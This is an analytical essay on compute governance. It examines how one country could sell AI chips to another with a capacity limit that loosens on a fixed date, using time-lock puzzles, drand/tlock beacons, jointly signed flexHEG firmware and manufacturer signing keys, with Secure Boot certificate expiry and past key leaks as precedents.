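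Rivest had also misjudged which way his estimate was wrong. Some years before the puzzle was solved, he told *New Scientist* that computing speed was growing more slowly than predicted and that the puzzle would probably take more than 35 years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *MIT computational puzzle still unsolved after more than a decade*.

Suppose A gives B a puzzle on 1 January 2027 that should take three years, and B starts at once. The actual time is three years multiplied by the forecast speed and divided by B's real speed:

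| B's speed compared with A's forecast | Computing time | B can read the licence in |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent slower | 3 years 9 months | October 2030 |
| As forecast | 3 years | January 2030 |
| Twice as fast | 18 months | July 2028 |
| 12 times as fast (Fabrot's margin) | 3 months | April 2027 |
| 230 times as fast (Cryptophage's margin) | 5 days | January 2027 |

A's forecast would probably be more accurate than those in the last two rows, because A would be looking three years ahead instead of twenty and could start from the best speed anyone has achieved. But Fabrot was one person with a desktop computer, and B is a government that could build special chips for the job. If A allows for this by making the puzzle ten times longer, and B turns out not to have such chips, B will wait thirty years instead of three.

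In 2019 Rivest set a successor to LCS35 that requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many, and uses a number 3,072 bits long, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). Solving it should take at least 15 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*. To finish in 2034, someone who started in 2019 would have to average about 150 million squarings a second, ten times Cryptophage's speed. Rivest has therefore assumed a large increase in speed this time, which may again be too much or too little.

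### A beacon that publishes the key

Rivest and colleagues preferred trusted agents, each of which would publish a new secret at fixed times, such as every hour. A sender would split the decryption key among several agents, so that the message stayed secret if a few were corrupt and could still be read if a few disappeared.

A public service called drand now offers something very similar. It is a randomness beacon, which publishes unpredictable numbers at regular intervals for uses such as lotteries and blockchains. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, has run it since 2019. The original network publishes a number every 30 seconds, and a newer one, quicknet, publishes one every three seconds.

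Each number comes from a digital signature on the round's number. Each operator holds a share of a signing key that has never existed in one place, and a minimum number of operators, the threshold, must take part in every signature. Anyone can work out today which round will fall on 1 January 2030, but producing its signature requires a threshold of operators.

Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023), in *tlock*, showed how to use that future signature as a decryption key. Ordinary multiplication is enough to show the idea:

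1. The operators' secret is 7. They multiply it by a public number, 3, to get their public key, 21.
2. The round for 1 January 2030 also has a public number, 11.
3. To encrypt, A picks a random number, 5, and publishes 5 × 3 = 15. A then calculates 5 × 21 × 11 = 1,155 and uses it to lock the licence.
4. On 1 January 2030, the operators publish the round's signature, 7 × 11 = 77.
5. B calculates 15 × 77 = 1,155 and unlocks the licence.

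A and B get the same answer because both have multiplied 3, 5, 7 and 11. With numbers this simple, B could find the operators' secret by dividing 21 by 3. The real scheme uses points on elliptic curves, where nobody has a practical way to do that division. It also replaces the final multiplication with an operation called a pairing. The operators do no extra work and don't know what anyone has encrypted.

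#### If the operators collude or stop

In early 2023 the league had 23 operators and a threshold of 13. Any 13 of them together could have calculated the signature for a round in 2030 ahead of time and opened everything locked until that round. They could have kept the signature secret, so A might have found out only when B's chips sped up.

Blocking a signature takes fewer operators than producing one, because if 11 of the 23 refuse, the remaining 12 cannot sign. As with split signing keys, a higher threshold would make misuse harder but blocking easier. Gailly and colleagues report that no cloud provider hosted more than 30 per cent of the operators' machines, and that the United States, South America, Europe and Asia each had at least one machine. This spread protects against a power cut or a bankrupt provider, but offers less protection if A can put legal pressure on 11 operators.

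The operators also change over time. When someone joins, the league gives every operator a new share of the same secret, so the public key stays the same and old encrypted files can still be opened (drand, 2023). But the old shares would still work together if enough operators kept them. A licence locked for three years therefore depends on former operators having deleted their shares as well as on current ones behaving well.

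#### The record to 2026

Gailly and colleagues reported 100 per cent uptime from August 2020 to early 2023. But a network can close without ever missing a round, and one of the league's networks did not last long.

In March 2023 the league launched fastnet, the first of its main networks to support timed encryption. A few months later, outside developers found that fastnet's signatures did not follow a technical standard. The mismatch was not a security flaw, but the league voted to replace fastnet with quicknet (Romailler 2023, *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*). Running both networks would have increased the load on the operators' machines by 90 per cent. The league decided to cut fastnet from 21 operators to 14, and its threshold from 11 to 8, before closing it. The operators would then delete their key shares, so nobody could ever open a file locked to a date after the closure.

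The league first planned to close fastnet in December 2023. drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set* later gave users until 31 October 2024 to move. The league could not warn them individually, because people can use the beacon without telling anyone. If A and B had locked a 2030 licence to fastnet, B would have had to ask A to relock it to the new network, and A could have refused.

The beacon appears to be still active. Protocol Labs, which had maintained its software for four years, moved the team into a separate firm, Randamu. A new operator joined in March 2025, according to the League of Entropy (2025). Cloudflare, which relays the beacon's numbers, updated its guide to the service in April 2026, and Karma's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* lists maintenance work for every quarter of 2026 under a grant programme. These sources give little indication of how often the beacon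 has failed since 2023. drand has published a post-mortem of a security problem in version 2.0 of its software, and its test network stopped producing numbers before that upgrade.

A and B could avoid relying on volunteers by setting up their own beacon. Suppose A, B and a group of neutral countries each choose three of nine operators, with a threshold of five. B would need two operators besides its own three to open the licence early, and A would need the same number to block it. The two governments would have to pay for the beacon until the last unlock, and agree in advance that neither could close it.

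### A licence locked until 2030

With a beacon, A can give B a licence that is already signed but that B cannot yet read:

1. In December 2026, A signs an ordinary licence for each chip, which raises its limit to full capacity.
2. A encrypts each licence to the quicknet round for the first moment of 2030. With 28,800 rounds a day, this is about 31.6 million rounds after the start of 2027.
3. A delivers the encrypted licences with the chips, and B makes as many copies as it likes.
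4. On 1 January 2030, B downloads the round's signature, decrypts the licences and loads them.

The chip needs neither a clock nor a network connection, because B decrypts the licence elsewhere and the chip only checks A's signature, as with any other licence. A could lock each year's licences to a different round, which would stop B from using up its 94 firmware licences ahead of schedule. The method works only if A knows in advance what each licence must contain, so it suits Petrie's counted requests but not the random ones.

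Encryption and decryption are quick. On a desktop processor, the faster of the two programs that Gailly and colleagues tested encrypted 539 keys a second and decrypted 1,014. At those rates, locking licences for 50,000 chips would take about a minute and a half, and unlocking them would take less than a minute.

B cannot see what is in the files, so A could hand over 50,000 useless ones and B would not find out until 2030. One solution is for B to choose 500 files at random after delivery. For each one, A reveals the licence and the random number used to encrypt it, and B repeats the encryption to check that it gets the same file. If A had spoiled 1 per cent of the files, B would have a better than 99 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. The drawback for A is that those 500 chips, 1 per cent of the fleet, can unlock three years early.

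After that check, these parties could still change the date:

| Who | How they could delay the unlock | How they could bring it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | By getting enough operators to refuse to sign | By giving B an unencrypted licence |
| The beacon's operators | If 11 of 23 refuse, or the league closes the network | If 13 of 23 collude |
| Country B | Only by choosing not to load the licence | By getting 13 operators to collude, or by breaking the encryption |
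| A thief with A's signing key | No way to do so | By signing new licences |

Whoever controls the firmware could install a version that ignores the licence. B would also still need A to supply licences for any replacement chips not in the original delivery.

A quantum computer is the most likely way for B to break the encryption. Gailly and colleagues accept that a sufficiently powerful one would decrypt everything encrypted with their scheme. The danger is small for an unlock a year away but harder to dismiss for one in the late 2030s. B could keep the encrypted files and attack them once it had the means, and A could not take them back.

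The fastnet closure is probably the best guide to what would go wrong in practice. To guard against another closure, A could lock a second copy of each licence to a separate beacon. B would then be stuck only if both beacons stopped, but collusion at either one would open the licence early. A could instead put the second copy behind a time-lock puzzle that would take perhaps ten years to solve at the fastest speed A thinks possible. The puzzle is a poor way to unlock a licence on a set date, but no vote can shut it down, and B would eventually get the licence.

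The chip could also check the beacon directly. Its firmware would hold the beacon's public key and a rule such as "run at full capacity after this round", and B would give the chip the round's signature on the day. B could not forge a future signature without the help of enough of the beacon's operators. B could hide recent signatures from the chip to make the date seem earlier, which would defeat an expiry date but would only postpone B's own unlock. A chip whose battery had died could use the same signatures to recover the date without asking A. However, the chip would be tied to one beacon, and moving to a new one would require new firmware.

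None of the best-known designs for licensed AI chips includes a licence that is signed in advance and encrypted until a set date. flexHEG relies on a clock or a cycle counter, and neither of Petrie's own designs includes a way to tell the date. Engineers would not have to invent much to add such a licence, because tlock's software is free to use and the chip would receive only an ordinary licence.

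## Rules that several governments sign and that may only loosen

A licence that takes effect on 1 January 2030 is no use to country B if new firmware makes that country's chips ignore it. Only the manufacturer signs the firmware on today's AI chips. flexHEG, the design with the protected clock, could instead have a group of governments sign it jointly, so that none could change the rules alone. Its designers have also considered a loosening-only rule, under which later updates can add permissions but never remove them.

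### A second processor that holds the rules

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the hardware in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. A small "guarantee processor", which checks the rules, sits in the same enclosure as the AI chip and its memory. All data and instructions going in or out pass through it, and it can read, encrypt or block them. If sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure wipes the secret keys and can also ruin the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

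The guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules. One rule might limit the number of operations used to train a single model. To enforce it across a cluster, each processor would attach a running count of operations to the results it passes on and block any step that would take the total over the limit. A cap on each chip's speed would not require this count.

Rival states would have to trust the guarantee processor, which checks the licence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that country A could build the enclosures for B's chips, because A has an incentive to make them strong. They would not let A build B's guarantee processors, because A could hide a flaw in the licence check and use it to restrict B. If each side instead supplied one processor and the device locked down when the two disagreed, either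 side could stop the chip by rigging its own processor. An interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), proposed three processors from different makers, with the device following any two that agree.

None of this will be ready soon. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set a goal of having compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, but Ansari still rated such schemes "speculative" in 2026. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip maker would need one to four years to build flexHEG into all the leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. If work began in January 2027, the older chips would drop out between September 2030 and late 2034. B's chips, due in 2027, would come too early, so they only illustrate how the rules would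 work.

### Dalrymple's original aim

David Dalrymple, who wrote the first report with three others, came up with flexHEG. He wanted chips that would enforce an agreed set of rules by themselves, with no software bugs and no way for the owner to tamper with them. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. To protect owners, the present rules had to limit future ones, because otherwise governments could later add a rule that made every chip report to them.

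In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) said the update system should let governments change the rules quickly, perhaps every ten minutes, so that they could respond to an AI emergency. It should also let them change who approves the rules and make updates that "irreversibly restrict the set of potential future policies". Country B would care most about this last ability, because in 2026 the approvers could sign an update that ruled out any cut in B's capacity. Afterwards, even a unanimous vote could not impose one.

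By April, the four authors had concluded that parts of this plan were probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot detect a user's intentions. For example, searching a computer system for weaknesses involves the same computation whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them. Governments would therefore need some information from outside the chip. Early enclosures would also need occasional inspections, so somebody would have to keep a register of owners and locations.

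Limiting future rules raised further problems. Each chip would need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could update and that was correct from the first day. The designers would also need a formal language precise enough to define a "backdoor" or a "kill switch". Even then, the authors saw little guarantee that governments with power over the rules would agree to limit that power.

If a scheduled unlock sets the limit as a single number, such as a percentage of full speed, the permanent layer can easily check a change to that number, accepting a move from 50 to 100 and rejecting one from 50 to 40. But an update could leave the number unchanged and add a different obstacle, such as a rule that the chip stops unless A sends it a new message every morning. The permanent layer would have to recognise every such obstacle, which brings back the problem of definitions. A could avoid this by making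 everything except the number permanent, but then nobody could repair the firmware.

### The basic configuration

Aarne and Petrie start from a simpler arrangement:

1. The approvers are a few major states or groups of states. The factory puts their public keys into the guarantee processor, which accepts new firmware only if all of them have signed it.
2. Each update has a lifetime, for example three months. The owner then has to install a newer one.
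3. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.
4. If the current update expires without an extension, the chip locks down or falls back to a permanent baseline set of rules.

Petrie and Aarne show a short program for checking signatures. It ignores unknown signers and duplicates, counts the valid signatures and accepts the update once the count reaches the required number. Designers could require a unanimous vote or a majority by changing that number.

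Requiring every government to sign a new rule makes abuse difficult, because the rule cannot target any of them without its consent. It also means the group can act on a risk only if the government least worried about it agrees. A larger group would be slower and would probably include a government even less worried. To keep the group small, smaller states could share a seat.

The main alternative is a vote in which *k* of *n* signatures are enough. A state can then block a change alone only if it holds at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few, because if two of three signatures are enough, a single refusal doesn't stop the other two. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one, other states could approve a rule that slows down the type of chip one country mostly uses.

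Each version has a limited lifetime, so owners can't ignore updates they dislike. The earliest versions might last only a month, so that bugs get fixed quickly. But lifetimes let any approver shut down every chip by refusing to sign the next update. An approver that had secretly broken the lock on its own chips would have a particular reason to refuse, because its chips would keep running while everyone else's stopped.

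Extensions remove much of that threat, but they can help an approver cheat if one signature is enough to extend the rules. Suppose the approvers all sign stricter rules after discovering a new danger, and one of them also secretly extends the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that stricter rules exist. Attestation would reveal the old firmware, unless the owner claimed that those chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to later research.

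Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a small cluster with slow connections to the outside, or specific jobs that the authorities have permanently approved, such as running a model they consider safe. The right level is hard to set, because a high baseline leaves the approvers little to govern and a low one hardly helps owners. Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be too difficult for early versions.

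### Three approvers and one promised increase

Suppose the approvers are A, B and a neutral country, C. On 1 January 2027, B receives chips that run at half speed, and A promises full speed from 1 January 2030.

If the three countries leave the increase until 2030, it is an ordinary update that all of them must sign, so either A or C can block it by not signing. B and C can keep extending the existing rules, so B's chips go on working, but only at half speed.

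If two signatures are enough, A cannot block the increase alone. But B and C could also approve it in February 2027, a month after delivery, over A's objection. A and C could cancel the increase or cut B's chips to a quarter of their speed. Both A and B would therefore have a strong motive to pressure C.

The three could instead sign the whole schedule before delivery, in a single update that allows half speed until 1 January 2030 and full speed afterwards. No one has to approve the change on the day, because the chip reads the date from its own clock. If new rules need all three signatures, the veto now protects B, because A cannot replace the schedule without B's consent.

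However, the schedule still expires unless it is extended. If it lasts three months, it needs 11 extensions to reach the end of 2029, and each extension needs two signatures. B can provide one, but must get the other from A or C. If there were a 2 per cent chance each time that both would refuse, B would have only about an 80 per cent chance (0.98¹¹) of reaching 2030 without a lockdown, and it would still need extensions after that.

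A might hesitate to refuse to sign an extension if its own chips followed the same rules, because those chips would lock down too. But A and C could sign an extension, use it on their own chips and withhold the file from B. To be safe, B needs a schedule that never expires, or a baseline that contains the same schedule.

| How the countries approve the increase | Who can block it against B's wishes | Who can bring it forward |
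|---|---|---|
| All three sign in 2030 | A alone or C alone | All three together |
| Any two sign in 2030 | A and C together | B and C together |
| All three sign the schedule in 2026, and it needs extending every three months | A and C together, by refusing an extension | All three together |
| All three sign the schedule in 2026, and it never expires | Nobody | All three together |

Designers could also require fewer signatures for some changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a smaller majority might be enough to adjust a number within a set range. B could ask for a version in which two countries can raise its limit but all three must agree to lower it. A would probably accept this only if the range widened on fixed dates, since B and C could otherwise raise the limit straight to full speed.

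### How optional updates produce a loosening-only rule

Aarne and Petrie call a loosening-only rule a "ratchet". (In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues had used the same word for the opposite danger, in which forced updates make the rules more and more intrusive.)

The simplest way to let rules loosen but not tighten is to stop forcing updates. The firmware never expires, and owners install a new version only if they want it. They would install an update that raised their chips from half speed to full speed, but ignore one that lowered them to a quarter. The chip doesn't have to work out which rules are looser, because its owner does.

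The result is a little weaker than a strict ban on new restrictions. B might accept an update that requires it to report how it uses the chips if the update also offers enough extra speed to leave B better off overall. Aarne and Petrie generally assume that chips block a return to earlier firmware, so B could not reverse the update. B would therefore need to read the code before installing it, which is one reason the designers want the firmware to be open source.

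If updates are optional, owners don't need to worry that a later government will impose arbitrary demands. But governments cannot add new kinds of control later, such as a requirement for operating licences. They also cannot start with permissive rules and tighten them when evidence of a danger appears, which Aarne and Petrie think is often the more sensible approach.

For these reasons, Aarne and Petrie think a loosening-only rule best suits limits that start out very restrictive. They imagine a major incident that convinces governments that the risks from advanced AI are real but leaves them very unsure how large the risks are. In this scenario, governments pause frontier research and treat any large computation as dangerous unless they know it is safe. New chips come with a ban on every job above a moderate number of operations, and later updates add exceptions.

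The restricted chips would go first to data centres that run approved models. Almost all other chips would still be unrestricted, so most other work could continue on them. Research would gradually move to the new chips after the pause, and further exceptions would cover important work unrelated to AI. Governments could also add controls on how people use powerful models. Research chips could be set to share an advanced model only with chips that prove, by attestation, that they have the newer firmware. Owners who wanted the model would install the update voluntarily.

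Aarne and Petrie attach no dates to these steps. Each exception needs new signatures, so an approver that gains from delay can keep asking for more evidence. Their rule would stop A from taking away the half speed B already has, but it would not get B to full speed. To reach full speed, B also needs the increase to be in the firmware from the start.

### Faults that nobody can force an owner to repair

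Suppose in March 2027 an engineer finds a fault that lets B's chips run at full speed. A writes a repair, but B has no reason to install it. If A could force the repair on B by making the old firmware expire, it could force a quarter-speed limit the same way. The chip checks who signed an update, which doesn't show whether the update is a repair or a new restriction.

Requiring B's signature on every update would prevent disguised restrictions, but it would also let B veto genuine repairs. A has several other options, none of them complete:

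- **Shut out old firmware.** In 2024, Petrie and colleagues suggested that up-to-date chips could refuse to work with outdated ones or to send them frontier models. They were unsure whether this would be enough of an incentive. If all B's chips had the same old firmware, they could still work with one another, so B would lose little unless it wanted models from abroad.
- **Reward the owner.** A could combine the repair with a small increase beyond what the schedule already promised. B would gain by installing it, but might start holding out for larger rewards.
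- **Check and retaliate.** Attestation would show inspectors which chips lacked the repair, and A could stop selling new ones to B. This works only while B still needs something from A.

A could also try to ship firmware with fewer bugs. Dalrymple is optimistic about formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program does what they intended. He cites HACMS, a 2010s project of the US defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that software can be free of exploitable bugs. Applying the method to Nvidia's drivers would take a lot of work, though he expects AI to do more of it. A lock that only compares a date with a speed limit is a much smaller program than a general rule-checker, so it is better suited to proof. Dalrymple is less sure that designers can secure hardware against physical attacks, and a software update can't strengthen a weak enclosure.

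A reasonable compromise would be to force updates for the first few months after delivery and then stop permanently. Engineers tend to find many of the faults in new firmware early, and a fault matters most when B has years of restrictions ahead. B would risk a forced update that added restrictions, but only while the deal was new and A presumably still wanted it.

### Better algorithms and fixed limits

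Better algorithms also make a fixed limit on computing less protective over time. Suppose the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model halves every year. By January 2030, a limit of 10²⁵ operations set in January 2027 would allow models that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ operations when the limit was set. Approvers with ordinary powers could compensate by cutting the limit to an eighth, but a loosening-only rule would prevent them from doing so.

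Aarne and Petrie accept this objection but reply that governments will face the same problem anyway. The world already has many AI chips without flexHEG, and no new rule can reliably control them. Anyone who can do something dangerous with a small computation could do it on one of those chips.

This reply is most convincing at the start. If every new chip had flexHEG and the world's total computing power grew as fast as chip sales have recently, the old chips would make up only a sixteenth of the total after three years. By then, a limit that was too loose would leave far more computing power open to misuse than the old chips would.

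Aarne and Petrie also give a broader answer to critics of computing thresholds. They argue that better algorithms usually help large training runs as well as small ones, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead. They can then use their stronger models to build defences against what weaker models can do. Rules therefore need to cover the most powerful models of the day, but they need not keep a particular level of capability out of reach forever. A rule that may only loosen can cover those models fairly well, because the largest training runs keep growing and the limit can rise with them.

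That answer would do little to reassure A if it fears a specific capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, because the defence has to work even against a developer who is years behind. Aarne and Petrie themselves say they cannot rule out serious threats from small amounts of computing. A could allow for this by starting with a limit of 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, which would permit roughly as much in 2030 as 10²⁵ permits in 2027. This would cut B's permitted training size in the first year by seven-eighths.

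### Commitments that the owner makes

Aarne and Petrie are not convinced that jointly signed rules are the best basis for an agreement between rivals. They compare such rules with agreements in which chips only report what they have done and states punish violations by other means.

Their model shows when a state would gain by breaking an agreement. They give the agreement a value of 1 and assume that winning an AI race is worth 1.5, that a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that catastrophe and defeat are both worth zero. If the state that breaks the agreement first has a probability *p* of winning when there is no catastrophe, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *p*. The state therefore gains by cheating only if *p* is above about 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 0.56, so the result depends heavily on how much a government values winning.

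Enforced rules may raise *p*. A state that secretly defeats the lock can use its chips freely while its rivals' chips are still restricted. Under an agreement based on reporting, the rivals can respond as soon as they detect the violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore think reporting would probably be more stable, provided it covers the risks that led to the agreement.

Petrie and colleagues describe an option between the two, which they call a binding commitment. The owner places a rule on its own chips for a fixed period and cannot remove it early, and the chips can prove to others that the rule is in force. They think the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's plan is probably to use flexHEG for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, but without forced updates.

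In that version, B would commit its own chips to half speed until 1 January 2030, and A would check the commitment before handing over the last parts or keys the chips needed. The limit would then lapse without a signature from A, C or anyone else, so the chips would be fail-open, although they would still need a working clock. If A decided in 2029 that full speed had become too dangerous, it would have to persuade B to renew the commitment, and B could ask for something in return.

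## Manufacturer keys and firmware updates

If country B commits to running its own chips at half speed until 1 January 2030, the commitment lasts only as long as the firmware that enforces it. On today's AI chips, the manufacturer alone decides which firmware is genuine. This matters most for the firmware licence that Petrie designed in 2024, because the regulator's public key is part of that firmware. The manufacturer could sign a new version with a different regulator's key, later unlock dates or no licence check at all, and the chip would accept it.

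### From the root key to the licence

The licence check would come near the end of the H100's start-up chain:

1. On some H100 boards, a separate security chip checks the stored firmware before the H100 may start from it, according to an Nvidia product brief that Petrie quotes.
2. The H100's security processor then checks the next piece of firmware, for which the driver supplies a digest and a public key as well as a signature, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.
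3. The management processor starts next, followed by a processor that handles encryption. This order comes from a reply to *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a question on Nvidia's developer forum.
4. In Petrie's design, the firmware would then use the regulator's public key to check the operating licence.

A public key supplied with the firmware does not show that the firmware is genuine, because a forger could supply a key too. Chips therefore usually store a permanent digest of the manufacturer's key and check the supplied key against it.

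The chip uses the root key to check the firmware, the firmware to check the regulator's key, and the regulator's key to check the licence. Anyone who controls one of these can replace whatever comes after it. If country A's regulator refuses B a licence, the manufacturer can still enable B's chips by signing firmware that doesn't require one. The regulator has no technical way to stop this. Having several regulators sign each licence, as Petrie suggests, wouldn't prevent it, because the manufacturer's next release could require one regulator's signature instead of three.

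Attestation gives B only partial protection, because a version that moved B's unlock from 2030 to 2035 would also be authentic Nvidia firmware. To detect the change, B would have to keep a digest of the agreed version and compare it with the digest its chips report.

B could decline to install a stricter version, but Petrie lists some ways to apply pressure: a legal order, easier export approval for owners who update, and warranties that require the update. Easier export approval might persuade a country that buys new chips every year.

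### The Secure Boot certificates that expired in 2026

Windows PCs have a similar chain, called Secure Boot, and in 2026 the industry had to replace keys in the middle of it on machines already in use. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), the platform key is at the top of the chain and typically belongs to the PC's manufacturer. The enrolment keys, one of which is Microsoft's, are below it. Holders of these keys can edit the list of signers whose start-up software the PC will run and the list of software it must refuse.

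The PC maker is therefore in Nvidia's position, and Microsoft is in the regulator's. Every Windows PC since Windows 8 had carried the same Microsoft certificates, issued in 2011. (A certificate is a public key packaged with its owner's name and an expiry date.)

| What the certificate is for | 2011 version expired | Replacement expires |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the two lists | 24 June 2026 | 2038 |
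| Signing other companies' start-up software | 27 June 2026 | June 2038 |
| Signing software on plug-in cards | 27 June 2026 | October 2038 |
| Signing Windows' own start-up software | 19 October 2026 | June 2035 |

#### Who had to act

Microsoft could use its old enrolment key to add its new certificates to the list of trusted signers. But to replace the enrolment key itself, it needed each PC maker to sign the new one with the maker's platform key, and some never did. On a Microsoft forum, a contributor told the owner of one affected PC that contacting the maker would be "probably fruitless".

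Windows Update delivered the new certificates to most PCs. Makers also had to update the factory defaults, the backup keys a PC returns to after a reset. Otherwise, a reset could stop the PC from starting, because the old defaults could not verify the signature on the new Windows start-up software. The owner then had to restore the missing certificate from a USB stick, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025).

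Faulty firmware also caused problems. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) reports that in one tester's small fleet, some ASUS boards applied the list of refused software only while Secure Boot was off, and some MSI boards ignored the updates. Microsoft sorted PCs by firmware version as well as model and paused the update for versions with known faults, so two PCs of the same model could be treated differently.

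The industry also started late. In *Secure Boot and CA Rollover*, Steve (2026), a developer of Secure Boot support for Debian Linux, cites a rule of thumb that replacement should begin halfway through a certificate's life, which for this one was about the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 and began signing other companies' start-up software with them in October 2025, when about 95 per cent of the old certificate's 15 years had passed.

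#### What happened to the machines left behind

PCs without the new certificates still start, as Microsoft (2026) repeated five days after the first certificate expired. Under the Secure Boot specification, firmware is expected to ignore the dates on certificates. In *Why?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, kraxel (2025) explains that this is because the only source of the date at start-up is a clock that anyone can easily change.

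The dates limit what Microsoft can sign with the old keys. After 24 June it could no longer use the old enrolment key to sign additions to the list of refused software. But files it had already signed keep working, and a Microsoft engineer said they have no end date, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft answers your questions as Secure Boot is set to expire* (2026). An owner who missed the deadline can therefore still install the new certificates, if the PC's firmware allows it.

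Dell's *Secure Boot Transition FAQ* rules out firmware updates for models whose service life ended before 2026. Dell says two older generations of its servers get none for the same reason. Such machines lose protection gradually, as attackers find new flaws in old start-up software that they still accept. Windows Latest (2026) gives the example of BlackLotus, malware discovered in 2023 that exploited old Windows start-up software whose signatures PCs still accepted.

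Another set of Microsoft certificates expires on 17 May and 19 June 2027, with harsher consequences. Windows uses them to confirm that it has reached a genuine update server. Computers that miss the replacements will lose access to Windows Update, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027*. Owners of supported versions can still download the missing update by hand.

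#### Keys for a ten-year promise

Suppose A sells chips to B in January 2027 and promises to raise their permitted compute every year until January 2037. If the key used to authorise the increases expires at the same time as the new certificate for Windows' start-up software, it will expire in June 2035. A would then need to put a new key on chips more than eight years old. Dell's policy shows that a manufacturer may no longer write firmware for hardware that old.

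Chips that did not receive the new key would keep the capacity they already had but reject the last two increases. B could not use those increases even if A still wanted to keep the promise.

A could avoid this by signing all ten increases in 2027, because files signed before a key expires still work if the chip ignores expiry dates. It could also install a second public key at the factory and store the matching signing key until needed. A could then issue licences for replacement chips in 2036 without asking the manufacturer for new firmware.

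Linux developers found another solution for PCs. Microsoft returned two copies of their start-up program, one signed with the old key and one with the new. Steve planned to combine both signatures in one file that would start on most PCs, old or new. Early tests found no problems, although he warned that faulty firmware might still reject the file. Licences could be signed twice in the same way during a change of keys.

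### Stolen and leaked keys

A long-lived key gives thieves more time to steal it. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and said it had copied about a terabyte of data. The group demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limiter from its graphics cards, and later that the company make its drivers open source. Nvidia kept the limiter until October.

The thieves published two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software. Both had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to make malware look like Nvidia's own software. Ignoring expiry dates keeps old machines running, but it can also let thieves go on using a stolen key. No public evidence suggests that the thieves obtained the keys for Nvidia's chip firmware.

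In 2023 attackers stole files from the PC manufacturer MSI and published keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a PC's firmware at the start of the boot process. Binarly, a firmware security company, counted 116 affected products. The manufacturer permanently sets the trusted key in fuses when it makes the PC, so MSI could not switch the affected machines to a new key.

In 2024 Binarly found that more than 200 PC models relied on a platform key whose secret half had leaked. The firmware supplier AMI had made the key for testing and labelled it "DO NOT TRUST", but several large manufacturers shipped PCs with it. Anyone with the leaked key could approve start-up software on those machines. Clive Robinson, a reader, commented under Schneier's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024) that disclosure of a root key is about the worst failure such a system can have.

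B could use a stolen copy of the regulator's key to forge licences for its AI chips, but the manufacturer's key would let it sign firmware that doesn't check licences at all. A thief hostile to B could instead sign firmware that damaged B's work, but would still have to get it onto B's machines. Petrie warns that an employee could be persuaded to add a backdoor to an official release, in which case nobody would need to steal the manufacturer's key.

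The usual response to the theft of a key is to make chips stop accepting it. The product brief that Petrie quotes lists key revocation among the H100's features, and Nvidia introduced a way to revoke firmware in earlier generations. But B could refuse to install a revocation, as it could refuse any repair, so revoking the key would probably protect only chips that A had not yet shipped.

Revocation can hurt an honest owner too. If the stolen key had signed the firmware containing B's schedule, revoking the key would make the chips reject it. B would then need replacement firmware from the manufacturer and would have to check that it contained the same dates.

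MSI's case suggests that a trusted key should be replaceable, but B's worry about the manufacturer is a reason to make it permanent. Each remedy below gives up some protection against a leaked key to gain protection against the manufacturer, or the reverse.

### Limiting the manufacturer's power

#### A second required signature

The chip could refuse any firmware that lacked a signature from a second party, such as a group of neutral countries. The manufacturer could not then change the schedule alone, and a thief would need two keys. If each key had a 5 per cent chance of being stolen over ten years, and the thefts were independent, the chance of both being stolen would be 0.25 per cent.

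Requiring two signatures works only if the chip's read-only code checks both. If ordinary firmware checked the second signature, the manufacturer could sign a version that skips the check. The H100s already sold therefore can't gain this protection through an update.

The second signature would also have to cover every part that can stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne note that several companies make the components on an AI accelerator board. A schedule with two signatures would be of little use if the maker of the network component could shut down the board with its own update.

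The manufacturer would still write the firmware and could refuse to supply repairs. It might also be the only party that fully understood the code, in which case the second signer would be approving it largely on trust. Linux developers have a precedent for outside review, in which a team checks the program that starts Linux on a PC before Microsoft signs it. But PCs check only for Microsoft's signature, so nothing in the machine would stop Microsoft from skipping the review.

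#### Public logs of signed firmware

A public log is a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly rewrite. Web browsers such as Chrome already require website certificates to appear in such logs. The manufacturer could record a digest of every firmware version it signed, and chips could reject any version without proof of an entry.

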